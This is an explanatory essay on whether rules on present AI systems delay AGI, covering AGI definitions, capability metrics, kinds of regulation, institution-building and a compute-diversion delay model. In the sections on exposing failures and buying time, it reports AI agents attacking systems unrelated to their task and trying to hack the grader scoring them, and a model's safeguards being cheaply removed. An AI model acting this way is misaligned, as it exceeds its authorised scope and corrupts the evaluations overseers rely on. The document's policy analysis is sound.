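# Does regulating current AI systems slow progress toward artificial general intelligence?

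## What counts as regulation, as AGI and as slower progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. Governments are writing rules for existing AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and several US states have passed their own laws.

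Defenders of rules on today's AI models say the rules protect people against AGI, either by slowing its arrival or by putting oversight in place beforehand. Critics say the same rules delay AGI and the cures and wealth they expect from it. Both assume that regulating a present system changes the research that leads to AGI. If it doesn't, the rule neither provides this protection nor delays these benefits, though it may still be wise or foolish on other grounds, such as privacy or fraud.

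Whether that link holds is a question of fact, separate from whether slower progress would be good. Two people can agree that a rule delays progress by a year and disagree about whether the delay is good. Not everyone who builds AI wants to move fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

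### The disputed definition of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg coined the term again independently in 2001. People have disagreed about its meaning ever since, which directly affects what counts as delaying AGI.

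The most concrete definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts an AI as AGI once it at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The paper uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to split intelligence into ten parts, such as mathematics, reasoning and working memory. Each part is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

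Under this scoring, a system needs all ten parts to count as AGI, so AGI arrives when the slowest part does. If that part is memory, a rule could delay progress in mathematics by a year without delaying AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, so a score of 100% would not show that a system could replace specialists at work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, which grades systems by how well they perform compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks. With graded levels, AGI has no single arrival date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the researcher François Chollet. He argues that test scores measure skill, and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason.

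*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that a system can be general only relative to a stated set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks and a budget of resources, so "we have reached AGI" is undefined until the speaker supplies all three. That seems logically right, but the word is still useful because most people who argue about regulation have roughly the same tasks in mind, those of desk jobs. The harder practical problem is that nobody is responsible for deciding whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the Levels of AGI framework comes from a laboratory with an interest in how its own systems are rated, and that it provides for no outside check or appeal.

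### How frontier models get better

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute, so a rule that counts operations can miss it entirely. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements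 that rely on checking who has how much compute.

Companies also use their models before customers can, or without ever selling them. This internal deployment can go wrong even without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for long-running tasks and saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then suspended their access while it built new tests and monitoring, though no law required the pause. "Current system" therefore covers any existing model, including one that only its maker's employees have seen.

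Much of that internal use is AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement, at its fullest, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic wrote there that it had not reached that point. But self-improvement can also be partial, and the human share of the work can shrink for a long time before it disappears. When a company uses its current model to build the next one, a rule on how it uses that model also applies to its research.

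### Four kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers measures with very different points of contact, and the simplest way to sort them is by what they touch.

A use rule governs what people may do with an AI system. The EU AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse for it. A release rule applies before or while a company offers a model to customers. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment before a provider opens certain services to the public. A development rule applies to training, or to use inside the company, before any release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An input rule restricts the resources AI research uses, such as chips, data or staff. In October 2022 the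 United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China.

A single statute can contain several kinds of regulation. The EU AI Act bans some uses, sets conditions for putting products on the market and places duties on the developers of large models, so whether it slowed AI depends on which part is meant.

### What "slower" means

A rule slows progress if some level of capability arrives later than it would have without the rule. Write $T_0(c)$ for the date on which developers would reach capability level $c$ with no rule, and $T_1(c)$ for the date on which they reach it under the rule. The delay is

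$$D(c) = T_1(c) - T_0(c).$$

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe both the date AGI arrives with regulation and the date it would have arrived without it. Comparing progress before and after a law therefore doesn't establish the law's effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best AI scores to April 2024, a few weeks before the EU adopted its AI Act. This doesn't show that the Act sped up AI, or that it did nothing to slow it, since the acceleration might have been larger without the Act.

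The delay also depends on $c$. A rule might add a three-month review to every new model. If the laboratory continues its research during each review, the public gets every model three months late, but the research is not delayed. If the research has to wait for each review, and AGI is six model generations away, the reviews delay AGI by eighteen months.

Delays can also shrink. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an effect they call overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. While training is limited, researchers can keep finding better methods that go unused, so a company that later escapes the limit can catch up fast. A rule that holds back release has a similar effect, because finished capability accumulates inside the company. In such a case $D(c)$ might be a year for the next model and close to zero for AGI. Larsen and colleagues still favour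 limits because time gained now can be worth the faster progress that follows, but that is a judgement about value and does not change the length of the delay.

So "delay" needs an object, and there are four candidates.

Public release is the date on which customers can first use a model. Adoption is how widely people and firms use AI once it is available to them. A law that makes a doctor check every AI diagnosis may slow adoption in hospitals without changing the model. Another measure is the capability of the best internal model, which can be well ahead of anything on sale. For example, OpenAI's own figures from November 2026 include an unreleased model that is more capable than GPT-6.2, its best public model. The last measure is the date on which AGI arrives.

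A rule can change any one of these without changing the others. If a rule keeps a finished model off the market, the laboratory still has the model. A ban on building new chip factories would hardly affect this year's best internal model, but it could delay AGI by years if AGI turns out to need the chips those factories would have made. The four do influence one another, for instance because sales fund research, but anyone who argues that a late product launch will delay AGI has to show that influence rather than assume it.

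### How people measure the pace

Any claim about delay needs some measure of capability over time. Four are in common use, and each leaves out something that matters.

**Benchmark indices.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so it becomes less useful for measuring progress once models answer nearly all of them correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that newer tests can measure progress when older ones no longer do. The index still measures only what the benchmarks test. The size of a point comes from a statistical model, so ten points at the bottom of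 the scale may not represent the same amount of ability as ten at the top.

**Task length.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a given model fails half the time. According to Anthropic, this "time horizon" has been doubling about every four months, from roughly four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Task length is easier to grasp than an index point, but it doesn't track difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although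 both are tenfold increases.

The tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the best models well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the second half of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Their update for METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is weaker evidence of ability at work that needs judgement, such as choosing what to research next.

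**Pretraining loss.** This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of $N$ pieces,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, $e^L$: a model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that laboratories should adopt it as a shared yardstick, and published OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them and found the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

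Unlike benchmarks, loss doesn't saturate, which is a major advantage. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a large omission that Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would seem to have made no progress in that time. Mowshowitz adds that laboratories split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their loss figures aren't comparable.

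In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov notes that it is uncertain whether the same fraction holds for the leading companies' closed models.

**AI's contribution to AI research.** If AI now helps to build AI, the most informative number might be how much it speeds up the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish the share of their research that AI performs, along with figures on oversight and on how they divide their compute. Output is easier to measure. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer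 was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress in capability, however, and Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Outsiders have trouble checking the harder versions. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even researchers at the two organisations, who had the evidence, were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, and in November 2026 the company declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this declaration on the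 overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from its existing models.

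## The argument that overseeing present models protects against AGI

People who say that rules on today's models protect against AGI can mean four different things. Some mean that oversight gains time by delaying dangerous capabilities. Some mean that it creates agencies, trains evaluators and establishes legal powers before anyone urgently needs them. Others hope it will reveal failures while they still do little harm, or that it will change which kinds of AI companies find worth building.

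Of the ways regulation might protect against AGI, only buying time requires slowing progress. Suppose a law makes every laboratory report its safety incidents, and AGI arrives on the same day it would have without the law. Officials would still know more about how these systems fail than they otherwise would, and some would have had practice responding. A rule that didn't delay AGI may therefore still have protected against it.

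### Building institutions early

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI can change radically in that time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from this mismatch in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that it had led safety advocates, including Anthropic, to concentrate on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. Agencies do take years to build, so the argument for overseeing present models depends mostly on whether oversight built around them will still suit future models.

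Britain has built an institution of this kind without restricting AI development. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor risks but chose not to regulate how companies develop frontier models. This gave the state its own specialists, and it is hard to see how hiring them could by itself have slowed anyone's research.

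Specialists without legal powers may not achieve much, though. Amodei has compared outside evaluators working inside Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That seems right, so the legal powers matter most. But they are also the easiest part to get wrong early, because a law has to define what it covers.

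Amodei concedes that laws written in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless paperwork while "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". His own 2026 proposal may have a similar weakness, since it would require outside testing only for models above a threshold of training compute. A threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. It might still have caught the most important ones. A commenter replying to backslashN's post pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure doesn't rule out that its strongest models exceeded that threshold.

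In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories posted online, a safety engineer is worried about unexplored capabilities in a new model. Her manager orders her to drop the matter and fix the model's slightly worse recognition of faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator won't approve the launch otherwise, and the regulations predate the technique that worries her. The story is fictional, and the only real-world parallel it offers is the ethics boards that review research on people. But the mechanism is plausible, since a company has a limited number of safety staff and must assign some of them to work the law requires.

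One remedy is to define the regulated systems by what they can do. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggests that rules for AGI might have to shift in that direction. This would avoid the problem with compute, but the law would then depend on capability measures that researchers still dispute. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that works from principles, which could at least change its definitions without waiting for a new statute. The risk of wrong definitions is a serious objection to detailed early statutes, but a much weaker one to hiring evaluators and giving an agency the right to inspect.

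### Bringing failures to light

In 2023 and 2024 Amodei responded to the uncertainty by proposing that developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that lawmakers could then use this evidence to write narrower rules. Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Disclosure can protect people against AGI only if the failures of present systems resemble those of later ones and the evidence reaches someone who can act on it.

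The best example so far is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident was a warning of a possible, more harmful failure, and it was one of two things that convinced Amodei that AI companies should slow down.

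Oversight of present models can give reasonable warning of danger in later ones, but little reassurance that they will be safe. A model may pass a test for deception because it is honest or because it is too weak to deceive its testers, so a pass is weak evidence about the next model, which may have the ability its predecessor lacked. Failures are much more informative. If a model already attacks systems that have nothing to do with its task, a more capable model trained in the same way might well do so too, and more effectively.

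The companies also control most of the evidence. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators only partly solve this. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers couldn't check those conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would be better able to check them, even if the public saw no more of the evidence.

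### Changing what is worth building

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that money steers how technologies develop and that regulations change where the money goes, "rewarding certain technological uses and punishing others". If hospitals and banks could buy only AI whose decisions a person can check, companies would have a reason to build such AI. AGI might then arrive no later but be easier for people to supervise.

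The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) goes further in *Keep the Future Human*, calling for society to prevent AGI and build other kinds of AI instead. Unlike Karpf's claim about incentives, this plan requires progress towards AGI to slow or stop.

The difficulty with Karpf's claim is that one general model serves thousands of uses. If a government bans social scoring, a laboratory loses a few possible customers and trains the same next model for everyone else. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* makes the related point that listing specific applications is "less fruitful" for AGI because AGI is so general. A rule on uses would redirect frontier research only if it affected a large share of the laboratories' income. Otherwise lawmakers would have to regulate the model itself, and many people think they shouldn't.

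### Regulating applications or the technology

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compares AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, a government worried about bombs should regulate bombs, because a law that made motor manufacturers liable for every misuse would also burden the makers of blenders. The British government took the same approach in 2022, promising to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" in a paper quoted by Ritchie and colleagues.

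Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would give society time to adapt. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the defence belongs downstream, for example in the email filter.

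The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that law should instead cover AI as a technology, starting at the research stage. Training gives models abilities that their developers did not plan, such as one language model's skill at chess, so any list of applications will be out of date. They also describe an experiment in which researchers spent roughly $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The professors acknowledge that getting instructions isn't the hardest part of making a bioweapon. But a law on applications could only punish someone who had already used the advice, and by then it might be too late.

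Ng's analogy also assumes that a person chooses the application. People decide what electric motors are used for, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that no person had picked. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) call rules against misuse "welcome but insufficient" while companies race towards AGI. The incident shows one reason why, since there was no misuser to punish. Slow adoption doesn't help much here either, because a laboratory can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise.

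Amodei takes nearly the opposite position to Ng. For applications, he worries more about rules that slow progress than about rules that miss dangers, citing medicine, where a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. For the models themselves, he wants binding safety tests. The disagreement is about whether the worst harms would come from an identifiable use, such as a medical device or a loan decision. If so, regulating applications is enough and slows research very little. But if the worst harms could come from the model's own actions inside a laboratory, application rules would hold back the benefits without addressing the main danger.

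British policy has been moving away from the view that only applications of AI should be regulated. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised doubts that this was enough, and the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI as well. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it had not done so by mid-2025.

### The case against rules aimed at AGI

In *Rules for Robots* (2023), James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes one of the more careful arguments against such rules. He separates prevention (top-down regulation) from resilience (relying on markets and the wealth they create to deal with whatever goes wrong). He then asks whether AGI is feasible, how bad its risks would be, and whether policy could reduce them at a reasonable cost.

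The answers produce eight possible cases. Resilience is the better choice in four and prevention is never clearly better, so Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default. But in those four cases AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or no policy can achieve the desired result, so prevention couldn't help. In the other four, the risk is real and a workable policy exists, and his table allows either approach. People disagree about these last four cases, and counting cases doesn't show which approach is better in them.

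Broughel's argument from the risks of regulation is better. Regulatory setbacks may have delayed the market release of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by up to ten years, and people who needed it died in the meantime. Broughel also warns against "Pascal's mugging", the reasoning that any sacrifice is justified if it slightly reduces the chance of human extinction. To guard against this, he demands evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He accepts the strictest oversight where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, for instance if some software made dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

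The dispute is partly about how much evidence lawmakers need before they act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because the benefits are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. In reply, the paper draws on Cass Sunstein, whom Broughel cites as a critic of the precautionary principle, but who accepts "a large margin of safety" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. Regulators who wait for better knowledge also may not get it unless someone obliges the laboratories to share what they know.

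In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller rejects the premise that there is anything to fear and traces the predictions of doom to three connected fallacies. If he is right, rules on AI can be justified only by the ordinary harms they prevent. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against dismissing the danger so completely, and is the kind of evidence Broughel asked for. But the harm was small, and the claim that much larger ones will follow is still a forecast.

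### Buying time and using it

Anyone who supports regulation as a way to gain time has to show that it slows the work that leads to dangerous systems, and that people would do something useful with the delay.

A rule that covers only release can fail because a model can be dangerous before it is released. OpenAI's agents hacked during a graded exercise, so a rule about what companies may sell would not have stopped them. Anthropic itself says that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Rules could also cover internal use. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports letting governments block training and internal deployment, but he admits that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls.

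A rule may also slow the wrong developers. Broughel argues that a pause could hold back well-intentioned firms and give malicious ones the upper hand. Anthropic has similarly said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is", in a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). This is a strong objection to voluntary restraint and to laws that companies can easily evade or escape by moving abroad. It is weaker against a law that binds every leading laboratory, although such a law can still favour some companies over others. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which a licensing rule wipes out useful open-source models and doubles the profits of the largest companies, which then have more money to spend on the AI race.

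The value of a delay, even one that affects everyone, depends on how people use the time. Amodei gives this as the reason he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, but wants a slowdown now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers can investigate its causes and test ways to prevent it. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

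Suppose models become strong enough to learn from in 2026 and critically dangerous in 2028, leaving two years for the research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both dates and still left two years. A six-month pause in 2026, once researchers have the models they can learn from, would delay only the second date and give them two and a half years. On this reasoning, the same pause would help far more now than it would have three years ago.

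If Amodei is right, the world lost little safety when governments failed to slow AI in 2023, and the case for slowing it now is strong. Safety researchers would need to keep their access to the most capable models during any slowdown. A rule that blocked everyone's access would leave them studying models too weak to teach them much about powerful ones. Laboratories would also have to spend the extra time on alignment, since they could just as easily use it to prepare more capable models.

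He may be wrong about 2023. His argument covers alignment experiments, but even without stronger models, governments could have used an extra six months to hire evaluators, and laboratories could have improved their security. He would presumably reply, as he argued in his June essay, that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. That is a fair objection to detailed legislation, but a less convincing one to hiring evaluators and improving security.

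He may also be too optimistic about studying present models, which could differ from AGI in the respect that matters most. Two more years of studying them would then teach researchers to control the wrong kind of system. Lifland thinks the problem needs many years, and doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In his group's model, a moderate rule making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model to improve the next would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Lifland is right, moderate rules on present models cannot delay AGI long enough to protect people, and would have to protect them by building institutions or exposing failures.

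The danger may also be smaller than Amodei believes. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptical blog post, recalls that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks quaint, and notes that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions. The commercial motive is a good reason to want outside checks on Anthropic's claims, but it has no bearing on whether current models are useful to study. The false alarm is more relevant, because delay can also do harm. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right about that and wrong about the danger, slowing down for a year or two would mean that people die of diseases that could otherwise have been cured by then.

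## How a rule could slow the research itself

A rule would give safety work more time, and postpone cures, only if it slowed research and not just sales. Making models more capable takes chips, data, skilled staff and the laboratory's existing models, most of which cost money. A rule could slow this work by reducing the laboratory's funds, diverting staff and chips to compliance, making researchers wait for a model, restricting chips or data directly, or leaving the company unsure what the law allows.

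### Lost revenue and investment

Rules on the use or release of AI systems can reduce a laboratory's sales. A ban on an application removes some customers, and a review before release delays the income from a new model. With less income, the laboratory may buy fewer chips, and investors who expect lower profits may invest less.

The effect takes time to reach the research because laboratories buy compute years ahead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) cites Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share offering, in which the company says it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments. Anthropic describes this compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves both customers and research. If a new rule drove some customers away next month, Anthropic would still have the chips that had served them and could use many of those chips for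 research, which might even speed up the research for a while.

If a rule reduced an AI company's sales, the company would still have to pay its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its commitments remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Those reserves could cover sales postponed by a few weeks, but not a lasting fall in demand. A short release delay therefore probably wouldn't slow Anthropic's research, while a ban covering much of its market might. A company with less cash would have to cut back sooner, unless it found new investors or sold more for the uses that remained legal.

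### Staff and compute spent on compliance

Tests, reports and record-keeping take work. Under a use rule, much of that work falls on customers, such as a hospital that has to check each diagnosis. Development rules and release rules are more likely to take staff and compute from research, since the people best able to test a frontier model may be those who would otherwise be improving it.

A company can avoid this loss by hiring more staff, and a government can reduce it by paying for the evaluators itself. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, favour the second approach. They want governments to build expertise, information and legal powers now, but not to restrict development until the need is clear. They expect such policies to have "a negligible impact on innovation" and to cost mainly taxpayers' money. They don't measure the effect, but the arithmetic below supports their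 expectation for compute. The effect on staff is harder to assess, because experienced researchers are scarce and a company may struggle to replace those it moves to compliance.

### Waiting to use a model

A rule on AI development can delay when a company's own researchers get to use a new model. This matters more for AGI than delaying the model's release to customers, because companies now use their current models to build the next ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes imposing such a delay directly, by letting companies use models for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after the models finish training.

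Under a waiting rule, researchers would still have an older model, so they would lose only what the new model would add to their work. That loss would be small when models are improving slowly and large when each model is much better at research than the last.

A deadline for the reviewer limits how long a developer must wait to release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed American rule under which a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. The office could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the evaluation missed its deadline, so developers would know the longest possible delay in advance. But if the office were understaffed, models would be released without being evaluated.

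### Limits on chips and data

Limits on chip exports or new data centres reduce the compute a laboratory can buy, and strict privacy or copyright laws can reduce the text it may train on. Laboratories can partly compensate by improving their algorithms, renting compute in another country, or using existing models to generate training data.

Chips are the more serious constraint for a company that already wants more than it can get. According to the filing that Gan cites, demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity. If a laboratory in that position loses chips, it has to give up something it wanted to do, although it might cut service to customers before research.

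Data rules can also make other rules harder to evade. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend most of their compute on outside customers, which would leave less for research. But a company could pay one of those customers to generate training data for it. Under the proposal, companies would therefore also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

### Legal uncertainty

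A company that doesn't know what a rule requires may run extra tests in case they're required, or postpone a training run until the regulator explains the rule. Any of the four kinds of rule can be unclear, but uncertainty affects research most directly when the rule covers training, internal use or inputs.

The Institute for Security and Technology cites a law Congress passed in 2022 that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. An unclear reporting duty like that probably takes up some of a laboratory's lawyers' time but does little to slow its research. An unclear ban on training dangerous models could slow research much more, because a company might abandon a training run that was in fact legal. Precise definitions and written guidance would remove most of this problem.

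Uncertainty could also speed research up for a while, if a laboratory hurried to finish a training run before an expected rule took effect.

### How much delay a smaller research share causes

The effect of diverting compute is the easiest to calculate. Gan (2026) derives a formula for it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper mainly about the race between laboratories. The formula covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which would be AGI by most definitions. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from an example by the AI Futures Project.

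Gan measures capability $F$ on a scale from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end, and assumes that it rises at the rate

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $K$ is the laboratory's total compute and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. The function $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research done with models of capability $F$, which rises tenfold over the period. The exponent $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so halving the research compute reduces the pace to about 71% of what it was.

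To find the arrival date, Gan divides both sides by $\phi(F)$ and integrates from the start of the period to the end. The left side then depends only on the technology, so a slowed laboratory needs the same total research effort as one at full speed. Setting the two totals equal and solving for the arrival date gives

$$T(x) = \frac{\ln\bigl(1 + (e^{\gamma T_0} - 1)\,(x_0/x)^{\varepsilon}\bigr)}{\gamma}.$$

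Differentiating this gives the time saved by a little more research:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma T(x)}}{g_K\,x}.$$

The symbols are:

- $T(x)$ is the arrival date, in months from the start, if the laboratory always spends the share $x$ of its compute on research.
- $x_0$ is the research share at full speed, 50%, and $T_0$ is the arrival date at full speed, 18 months.
- $g_K$ is the monthly growth rate of compute. Gan sets it at $\ln 2/6$, so that compute doubles every six months.
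- $\gamma$ equals $\varepsilon g_K$, or $\ln 2/12$. It is the growth rate of $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$, the research effort that the compute supports, which therefore doubles every twelve months.
- $\tau(x)$ is the number of months saved per unit increase in the research share, for a small increase.
- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $e$, about 2.718, is its base.

If a rule halves the research share from 50% to 25%, $(x_0/x)^{\varepsilon}$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and $e^{\gamma T_0}$ is $2^{18/12}$, or about 2.83. The quantity inside the logarithm is then $1 + 1.83 \times 1.41$, or about 3.59, so arrival takes 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of only 4.1 months.

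The delay is this short because compute keeps growing. Six months after the start, the laboratory's compute has doubled, so 25% of it is as much as 50% was at the beginning. If the laboratory did no research for those six months and then began, it would follow the full-speed path six months late. Because it does some research in those months, the delay is 4.1 months. Gan calculates that the delay would be 7.5 months if compute did not grow. To delay arrival by a full year while compute grows, a rule would have to reduce the research share from 50% to 7.7%.

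For small changes, $\tau(x)$ is more useful. At the full-speed share it is 11.2, so moving one percentage point of compute out of research delays arrival by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. This delay depends only moderately on the assumptions. It ranges from 0.07 to 0.15 months if the full-speed period lasts between 9 and 36 months, and it is 0.09 months if research starts with 65% of the compute. Laboratories' actual shares also differ. OpenAI devoted about half its compute spending to research in 2025, while Anthropic devoted at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to uses other than serving paying customers, including research and free users.

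Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The formula leaves out staff and covers only the period after AI has automated software engineering. Its most important assumption for judging regulation is that a rule doesn't change how fast compute grows. A rule that also discouraged investment in chips would cause a longer delay than the formula predicts.

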